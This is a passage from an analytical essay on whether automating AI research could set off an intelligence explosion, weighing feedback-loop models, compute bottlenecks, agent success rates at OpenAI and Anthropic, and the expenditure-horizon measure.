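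The feedback sustains itself only under a favourable combination of inputs, and the better uplift estimates make this less likely. On present evidence, the feedback is more likely to be too weak, but this conclusion rests on growth rates that companies could measure far better than outsiders can. The most useful figures would be the training compute of recent models and how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and agents.

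### The argument from a workforce 100 times larger

Today's uplift may be a poor guide to what happens once AI can do all of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that full automation could bring a radical acceleration. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

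Chan and colleagues first estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In an AI research benchmark, agents used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of two million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more compute than today's models, and running that many would leave OpenAI no compute for its customers.

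This workforce would then grow without any new chips, because whenever researchers halve the cost of running a model, the company can run twice as many copies. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by between nine and 900 times a year, depending on the task, and a substantial part of that came from better software. Chan and colleagues conclude that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, the automated workforce would grow 100-fold in months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

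A huge workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the problems may get harder faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues therefore also rely on the return to research, r. They assume that doubling efficiency doubles the effective number of AI researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, this amounts to setting the product of the other two elasticities to one, so acceleration depends on whether r is above one.

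Cunningham and colleagues' own value for r is exactly one, which would mean steady progress after full automation. Chan and colleagues use estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. From the average of the underlying figures, they calculate that each doubling of efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

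The estimates of r are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent intervals include values well below one, at which progress would slow even with full automation. The estimates also use the number of people publishing in an area as a stand-in for research labour. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, which may have made the research look more productive than it was. Chan and colleagues note that r could also be higher than estimated, since most of the estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining.

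Their assumption about the workforce is easiest to defend when the gains make models cheaper to run. When the gains make models cheaper to train, the company gets better researchers instead of more of them, and it is unclear how many average researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable" in this case.

They discuss four frictions that could slow the loop:

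- Discoveries become harder to find, and a larger workforce duplicates more of its own work.
- Experiments need compute, and training needs data.
- Some research tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest.
- Some steps take a long time however many researchers there are.

The calculation of a tenfold pace accounts only for the growing difficulty of discoveries, not for other frictions. Leaving out the time that research takes is a particular problem, because by the end of that year and a half efficiency would have to double about every two weeks, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. Companies might avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by using the efficiency gains to shorten training. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far these approaches can go.

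Chan and colleagues don't claim that the explosion has begun. Citing an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, they agree that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The two groups mostly describe different situations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what AI adds to research while people still do much of the work, and Chan and colleagues ask what would happen once people no longer do. Full automation would make research effort respond more strongly to capability, possibly much more, because no part of the work would then depend on the number of people. Weak feedback today is therefore only limited reassurance that the feedback will still be weak in a few years.

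### Why fast progress doesn't settle the question

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition by another route. He defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI, which works much like the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes. If it is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive generations of AI, and if it is below one, the effect fades. He writes it as χa/σ:

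- a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity.
- χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare the strength of the loop with the growing difficulty of research, but their condition counts that difficulty as part of the return to research. Burtsev's version shows more clearly that an agent's discovery adds nothing to the loop if nobody checks it or builds it into the next model. A company could therefore strengthen the feedback by getting better at reviewing and using what its agents find, even if the agents get no smarter.

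He also includes the delay before an improved AI begins to affect research. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and the delay is six months, a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of 1.2 every six months, or 1.44 a year, no matter how quickly the company runs its experiments.

In Burtsev's basic model, more chips and researchers speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because the company also reaches the harder problems sooner. Progress can therefore be rapid whether or not the feedback sustains itself. METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which shows that the feedback is substantial but not that it is self-sustaining. It would be stronger evidence of self-sustaining feedback if each equal gain in AI's research ability added more to the next gain than the previous one did. A loop that has only just become self-sustaining might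 look like ordinary progress for some time.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still have large effects. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number stays below one throughout, yet AI reaches his marker for human-level general ability after about 21 years instead of 24, and a much higher marker after 74 years instead of 96. He chose the scenario's input values to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured most of them, so these timelines are not forecasts.

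Burtsev also shows that the loop can extend beyond one company. Two companies that each have a reproduction number of 0.7 could not sustain an acceleration on their own. But if each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, the combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold. Published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs all carry improvements between AI companies. How much they carry is also unmeasured, but feedback too weak to sustain itself inside Anthropic or OpenAI might still sustain itself across the industry.

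## How far compute limits the pace

Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of AI researchers accounts for the chips needed to run them. The AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas, and a company's supply is limited. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for its research and expects that it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. How much compute limits an early feedback loop depends on whether researchers, human or AI, can make the same progress with fewer experiments. There is surprisingly little evidence on whether they can.

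### Experiments, training runs and agents on the same chips

An AI company divides its chips among experiments, final training runs, agents and customers. If it has 900 chips running experiments and 100 running agents, moving 100 chips from experiments to agents doubles the number of agents. The agents can then prepare twice as many experiments, but the company has 11 percent fewer chips to run them on.

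An episode at OpenAI shows how easily chips move between uses. In August 2026, the company restricted where staff could run Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run.

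OpenAI notes that training a frontier model and running a fast agent place different demands on hardware, and it has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, for inference. The more of these specialized chips a company buys, the less freely it can shift compute between running agents and running experiments.

Final training runs use a small part of AI developers' R&D compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to them. The other 90 percent was experimental compute in a broad sense, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. They report that Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu found similar ratios for Chinese companies in 2026, and that Jacob Morrison and colleagues did for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

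At that ratio, cutting the final run in half would give a company only about 6 percent more compute for experiments. The ratio also suggests that companies value experiments highly, since OpenAI could have trained a far larger model with the same chips. But the 90 percent may include failed runs and models that OpenAI never released, so it may overstate how much compute goes to testing new ideas. It also covers only compute, and one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model.

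Agents are the newest use of research compute. OpenAI reports that their share of it grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so they must have started at 1 percent or less. A starting share of 0.1 percent would have grown to 10 percent, as much as final training runs took in 2024, but a starting share of 0.01 percent would have reached only 1 percent.

### What researchers spend on agents and what they would give up

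Spending on agents has kept growing since July. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher there used more than $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August. OpenAI says the figure had reached $2,400 by October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, up from $11,000 in September.

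At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, but OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to use its own models. Running agents on chips that would otherwise sit idle costs the company little more than electricity, while using capacity that customers would have bought means giving up revenue much closer to the list price. The second case is probably more likely, since OpenAI describes a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models grows faster than capacity.

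*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that agent time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The rise reflects both longer hours and more agents working at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least 16.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. In a separate question about headcount, the median was 40 percent.

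The size of these sacrifices puts an upper limit on how much the agents can be worth. A researcher who would give up 30 percent of the team's compute to keep the agents, and no more, thinks the team would get as much done with agents and 70 percent of its chips as with all its chips and no agents. If extra chips become less useful as a team gets more of them, losing 30 percent of the chips should reduce the team's results by no more than 30 percent. The agents would then raise the team's output by at most about 43 percent. The same reasoning applied to headcount gives at most 67 percent.

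Both limits are far below the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, although the two companies may differ. A likely reason is that the OpenAI question made people think about what their whole team achieves, including the experiments that agents cannot speed up. The answers may also be distorted, because people may have been reluctant to trade away colleagues or may have expected to catch up on delayed experiments after three months.

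The survey also suggests that staff would find it worse to lose a given percentage of their compute than the same percentage of their colleagues. That makes sense if agents can take over part of a colleague's work but cannot replace compute.

### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

A team with ten possible changes to a training method could test all ten, or it could spend a month studying old results, find reasons to reject seven, and test only three. That month of study is expensive if people do it but may be cheap if agents do. If it is cheap, a company with a huge AI workforce could get much more from each chip. Sceptics reply that ideas still need testing eventually, and that the most important tests take a lot of compute.

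Economists describe this disagreement with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). With labour and compute given equal weight, research effort is:

effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The elasticity, σ, measures how readily a company can swap one input for the other. If wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per unit of labour. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either increasingly limits what the other can contribute. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Kwa used, and effort is the square root of the product of compute and labour.

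Suppose that compute stays at 1 while AI raises labour from 1 to 10. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and effort is 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8. Ten times the labour has not even doubled the research. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10x labour | Effort with 100x labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
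| 0.8 | 2.7x | 5.3x | 16x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is below one, adding AI labour alone can't raise research effort past a ceiling. The height of that ceiling depends heavily on σ. At 0.8, labour and compute are still complements, but unlimited labour could multiply research effort by 16. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. When σ is 0.5, raising that weight to three-quarters lowers the ceiling from 2 to about 1.3.

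In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what this means for an explosion driven by software alone. Like Chan and colleagues, they assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the supply of chips stays fixed. If σ is above one, the outcome again depends on whether the return to research is above one.

If σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling. Progress can then explode only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that even a fixed staff of humans would eventually cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. But their result concerns growth without limit, and does not rule out a large speed-up before research effort reaches that ceiling.

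### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covered one company in one year and included their estimates of staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the amount of research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, so they could examine how strongly companies had shifted from people to chips.

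The first version of the model uses raw compute and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that a one percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6 percent more research compute per employee. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion.

The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest current models. If trial runs stay at a tenth of the size of the frontier model, each one takes ten times as much compute when the frontier model becomes ten times as large. This version therefore uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run instead of its total compute. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable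 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments produces no extra progress.

The same history supports both answers because one version uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. The price of a calculation fell steeply while companies put more of their budgets into compute, which looks like firms switching to the cheaper input. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still put more of their budgets into these experiments, presumably because they could not do without them.

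Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but they point out evidence against it. If raw compute were all that mattered, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. The ratio appears to conflict sharply with the estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute, though the two sources may draw the line between research and training in different places. The level of the ratio does not affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which depend only on how inputs changed over time. But a change in the ratio over the decade would affect them a great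 deal, especially in the second version, because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, and the companies they studied were mostly adding compute faster than people. Automated research would reverse that trend, giving companies far more labour per chip than any in the sample had. An elasticity estimated from these years could therefore be wrong for automated research, even if the data were perfect.

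### Better-chosen and smaller experiments

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote a 2025 report for the research group Forethought on whether automated AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion. Both also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which replies to the compute objection. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they doubt that experiments need to grow that fast. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and with more research they could plausibly learn to do it better.

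Whitfill and Wu's second version can account for this reply because it includes a number for how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn what would happen at full size. If a run at one-thousandth of the frontier scale is informative enough, the company can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one at full size. If that number stays fixed, their results don't change, because it helps equally at every stage. But if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs, the same chips would support more and more useful experiments.

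Choosing experiments better would also get more improvements from the same compute, but only up to a point. Suppose that one trial in ten leads to an improvement. An AI that could identify half of the failures in advance, without rejecting any successes, would reduce the number of trials per success from 10 to 5.5. Identifying all the failures would reduce it to one, so better choices could save at most a factor of ten. A workforce that grows 100-fold would soon use up that saving. To gain more, the company would have to shrink its experiments or speed up the code that runs them.

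Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own test of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But TechRadar reports that AI systems at OpenAI still struggle to plan experiments. Cheap AI labour can also waste compute, as the agents in Epoch AI's rediscovery test did with their repeated runs.

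Agents can also get more out of existing chips by improving the software that runs on them. The clearest case is the 20 percent cut in OpenAI's serving costs, to which GPT-5.6 Sol contributed. OpenAI also says that other improvements let the system generate over 15 percent more text from its compute, and that Sol achieved several efficiency gains autonomously.

If a company splits its chips evenly between serving customers and research, serving customers with 20 percent less compute frees a tenth of all its chips, enough to increase research compute by 20 percent. Where customer demand already exceeds capacity, the company may prefer to sell the extra capacity instead. These savings also have a limit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that a kernel that is already 50 percent efficient can at most double in speed.

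### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are useful only if their results still hold in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that the most important improvements of the past decade helped far more at large scale than at small.

They began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see where the gain came from, they took a small modern Transformer, swapped its newer components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted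 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 2017 training budgets gives a factor of roughly 77, and extending it to 2023 budgets gives a factor of 352 for the switch to an early form of the Transformer. A change in how companies divided compute between larger models and more training text adds another factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets.

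Including the smaller improvements, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. For someone training very small models, progress over the same period might have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give from better hardware in ten years.

This also means that growth in compute can look like a series of algorithmic discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that makes one improvement to its Transformers, which doubles their efficiency at every scale, and then only makes the models larger. Its algorithms seem to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they show no further gain over ordinary Transformers after the first doubling. If some past progress was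 of this kind, it would slow once companies stopped getting more chips, however many agents they had.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. In the usual model, capability C is simply algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T. The extreme case is:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If both are 10, capability is 100. If automated research doubles A to 20 while T stays at 10, capability remains 100, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. Once T also reaches 20, capability rises to 400. Under these conditions, even a brilliant AI workforce would accumulate algorithms that improve capability only once more chips are available.

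No one claims that AI follows this formula exactly, and the evidence for the milder version has limits. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and small errors in the trend would change them a lot. They also studied only pretraining. Reinforcement learning and other methods that have become important since 2023 may behave differently.

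A shortage of compute could make discoveries harder to find as well as harder to use. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm might look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small runs but still be the better choice at full scale. A company that tests only at small scale could therefore discard an algorithm as important as the Transformer.

Extrapolating from small models has worked in one case and failed in another. Gundlach and colleagues could detect the Transformer's growing advantage with very small models by comparing several sizes and following the trend. Chan and colleagues hope AI will improve this kind of extrapolation. But the second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake that came from extrapolating. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, and later studies traced its errors partly to the small size of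 the models behind it. The rule worked well in the range where they had tested it, but following it above that range wasted more and more compute. Running more experiments at small scale would not necessarily have exposed the error.

Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that researchers found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year, and so had little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed supply. An AI workforce with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, as university researchers with small budgets already do. Rapid progress on fixed compute might then be possible after all, though it would come from different kinds of discoveries than those behind today's models. No one knows how many such discoveries exist.

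### The slower loop through revenue

The number of chips, treated as fixed so far, is in practice growing quickly. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use in their estimate of research effort. AI helps pay for this growth because better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips for the training, experiments and agents that produce better models.

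Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, with Anthropic's growing unusually fast. But investors still finance most of the spending, so budgets depend more on expected than current revenue. Spending can therefore grow faster than sales while investors are optimistic, and the loop can stall if they lose confidence, even if the models are improving. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, this loop adds to the software feedback, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone.

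The revenue loop is slower because it depends on making chips and building data centres. A company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while hardware improvements typically take years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues note. Local opposition can add to the delay. The Economist counted at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. It is also easier for one company to outbid others for chips than for the whole industry to expand at once.

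Even with a severe compute bottleneck, research effort would keep growing for as long as companies kept adding chips. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and AI labour becomes practically unlimited. Research effort would then rise once, to twice what the same compute would have supported with the original balance of people and chips, and after that it would grow only as fast as the chips do. At 3.3-fold a year, that is close to the threefold growth in research effort that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for recent years.

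Compute would limit research more if experiments had to keep up with the size of frontier models. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year over the long run, faster than the supply of chips is growing now. If both rates continued and research kept the same share of the chips, the number of near-frontier experiments the industry could run would fall by a fifth to a third each year. Companies could prevent this by letting their largest models grow more slowly, but that would itself be a drawback.

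### How a company could measure the trade-off

An AI company could measure the elasticity directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. Reassigning people is expensive, so they propose varying the amount of AI labour instead. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled, which would be cheaper still.

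The survey of managers would probably not narrow down σ much, because doubling the labour has a similar effect at quite different values of σ. With equal weights and fixed compute, it raises research effort by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5, 1.41 if σ is 1, and 1.46 if σ is 2. Nobody can judge a hypothetical speed-up that precisely. A tenfold increase in labour would make the differences clear, with factors of 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3. That would be far too expensive with human researchers, but it is feasible with agents to the extent that they can do a researcher's work.

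Agent use at OpenAI already varies by about this much. Researchers at the 90th percentile use almost ten times as much agent time, by value, as the median researcher. Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because heavy users may have projects that suit agents, or more chips to begin with. To avoid this problem, the company could randomly assign some teams ten times the agent budget of others for a few months, with the same experimental compute for all. It could then test every team's best improvements in training runs large enough to show whether the gains last.

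## Whether the remaining research problems are too hard

Extra agents and chips speed up research only while there are improvements left that the agents can find. Agents could stop finding them because some research tasks, such as planning a long series of experiments, may be beyond their ability. Improvements may also be getting scarcer, so that even an excellent researcher makes less progress each month. A more capable model can do harder tasks, but if improvements are running out, it may only find the remaining ones sooner.

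### What OpenAI's agents find hard

In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often agents finish different kinds of work on their own:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
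| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and those for communication, analysis and infrastructure from TechRadar. Some of these categories are broader than others and may overlap.

The gap between monitoring and launching training runs may arise because a launch requires an agent to get more things right. An agent monitors a run by comparing the run's readings with their expected values and reporting anything that looks wrong. To launch a run, it has to get the code, data, settings and hardware right together, and a single mistake can spoil the run. If a launch had five steps and the agent got each one right 81 percent of the time, only about 35 percent of launches would succeed. The tasks may also differ in length, which could contribute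 to the gap.

Agents can be useful even when their success rate is low. Inference code has the lowest rate, yet GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut OpenAI's serving costs by 20 percent. Researchers can often test quickly whether such code is faster and still gives the right output, and discard whatever fails. With a 25 percent success rate, four independent attempts have a 68 percent chance of producing at least one that works. Analysis has a much higher success rate, but a wrong interpretation of an experiment can look just like a right one. TechRadar reports that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

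Models' performance is also uneven outside the companies' daily work. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but do badly on complex debugging. Naam sees a similar gap between benchmarks and real work. He finds that the tasks models can complete with 80 percent reliability are 33 times as long when estimated from METR's benchmark as when calculated from OpenAI's internal data. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to mark them.

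The studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite don't support a clear division in which agents can carry out research but can't come up with ideas for it. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), which involved more than 100 language researchers, found that AI-generated ideas got high ratings relative to human ones. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) followed four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both taste and execution. An idea that is rated highly as a proposal may still not be worth a month of computing time to test.

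### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has directly tested one part of research judgement. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It then showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's next step or the tested model's was better.

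Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons. In April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so this doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the company's researchers. Suppose two equally good researchers make their mistakes at different times. If a test includes only the moments when one of them went wrong, the other will win most of the comparisons. Opus 4.5's score of 51 percent on such moments therefore suggests that it was worse than the researchers overall.

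Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, and the result depends heavily on which moments are selected. A footnote reports that when the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If that rate applies to Mythos Preview and every decision resembles those in one test or the other, the judge would prefer the model's suggestions more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions.

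The comparison between models is more useful, because both were tested on the same moments. With 129 cases, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the 13-point rise is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The judge also had to imagine where Claude's suggestion would have led, since nobody tried it. Anthropic could get a better comparison by showing the same transcripts to other researchers. If their suggestions won 75 percent of the time, Mythos Preview's 64 percent would look less impressive.

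Even with its present judgement, Claude could be useful as a second opinion. But a researcher who doesn't know whether she is about to make a mistake won't know when to take its advice. The test also covers only small decisions within an investigation that somebody had already chosen. Deciding which investigation to start is harder, and feedback on that decision may take months.

### Why improvements get scarcer

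Even if agents eventually become good at all these tasks, they would still face a difficulty that has affected human researchers for decades, which is that progress can take more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues rely on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), for evidence that this has happened in agriculture and semiconductors.

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard model of this effect, due to the economist Charles Jones:

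new improvements per year = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and A is the efficiency reached so far. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps, and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.

If λ and β are both 1, the formula reduces to L, so a fixed number of researchers adds the same absolute amount of efficiency each year. Each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the last. If efficiency takes one year to go from 1 to 2, it takes two years to go from 2 to 4 and four years to go from 4 to 8.

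These values match Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the return to research in AI, λ divided by β, is 1. If research effort had stayed fixed for five years instead of tripling each year, efficiency would have risen about 6.5-fold instead of 243-fold. Fast progress therefore doesn't show that improvements are easy to find, because companies may just be adding enough research effort to make up for the growing difficulty.

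### The apple-picking model

Agents may run into this difficulty sooner than people do. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the mathematician Terence Tao, among others, have remarked that AI contributes to frontier research but picks only the low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps to optimise a program to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the lower branches.

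One AI agent may achieve as much as one person does in a week, but two agents do not achieve as much as two people. The first agent uses up the easy improvements and leaves almost nothing for the second, while people can go on to harder ones. Cunningham and Shetty estimate, from what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimisation problem by about as much as a month of professional work. The agents then stalled until they had a stronger model or better supporting code.

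The model helps explain why agents can look brilliant on one program and ordinary on another. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up was on a small training program with a lot of room for improvement, whereas AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's heavily optimised Gemini by 1 percent. The difference may have more to do with how much people had already optimised each program than with how capable the agents were.

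It also means that a new agent can cause a jump in progress without a lasting increase in pace. Suppose a team finds ten improvements a year, and a new agent finds 30 more within a month but can't find the rest. The team gains three years of progress, then goes back to finding ten a year, or fewer if the remaining improvements are harder.

Recent figures from OpenAI are compatible with this account. Infobae reports that by October, OpenAI's researchers were running 11 times as much agent time as in May. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. Agent time has therefore grown far more than the pace of progress. But the two indices use different tests, and work that agents did in October may not affect a released model for months. A shortage of experimental compute could produce the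 same pattern.

The metaphor leaves out some of the ways agents help. An agent that can't find a difficult improvement alone can still help a person find it, as when Codex suggested the change that made one OpenAI researcher's idea work. New designs also create new easy improvements. When a company changes the architecture of its models, for example, it needs new code to run them, which nobody has optimised yet.

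### How far an agent's money goes

Cunningham, Shetty and two colleagues then proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure of how far agents can get. METR (2026) published it in July with a first test on the NanoGPT speedrun.

The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Contestants publish their code, so others can see what they changed to set each new record. In an April note, METR had already studied how much people and agents contributed to 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, according to 4o4-ai.

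The expenditure horizon is the budget beyond which people achieve more than an agent for the same money. To find it, researchers estimate how much faster people and the agent could each make the program at different budgets, counting the cost of human labour, agents' tokens and computing time for experiments. This gives one curve for people and another for the agent. If the agent does better on small budgets but its curve flattens out sooner, the two curves eventually cross at the expenditure horizon.

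METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement by people costs very roughly $2,500 in labour. The Decoder reports that individual models had horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole speedrun. A horizon of $2,500 would be 1 percent of that total. At the time of the study, agents working alone had barely contributed to progress on the speedrun.

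This is the best evidence here that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do, because it measures both on the same scale. But the agent runs were preliminary, and METR tested only GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra made what Zvi Mowshowitz called a huge jump on OpenAI's own NanoGPT test. That suggests the July figures are out of date, though the test doesn't give a new horizon because it doesn't compare the model's costs with people's.

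Newer models could extend the horizon by using less compute for the same work or by finding improvements that older models missed. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 matches its predecessor's performance with 26 percent fewer compute steps on average. Such savings would help an agent that is still finding improvements, but they would do little for one that has stopped, because more attempts don't help if they all fail.

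A low horizon is also weak evidence of how useful agents are across a whole company. If a company has 200 internal programs that nobody has had time to optimise, spending $1,000 on an agent for each could be an excellent investment. The total saving could be large even if people would be better for serious work on any one program.

### Why AI help may come in spurts

Even very capable agents can run out of improvements to make in one part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways this could make an acceleration temporary.

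Some programs have limited room for improvement. A kernel running at 50 percent efficiency can at most double in speed, and once it reaches 90 percent, it can speed up by at most about 11 percent. Other parts of AI research have much more room for improvement, and some algorithms have already become hundreds or thousands of times more efficient.

The other limit comes from parts of the process that AI doesn't improve. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps, each costing 50, and that agents can improve only one of them:

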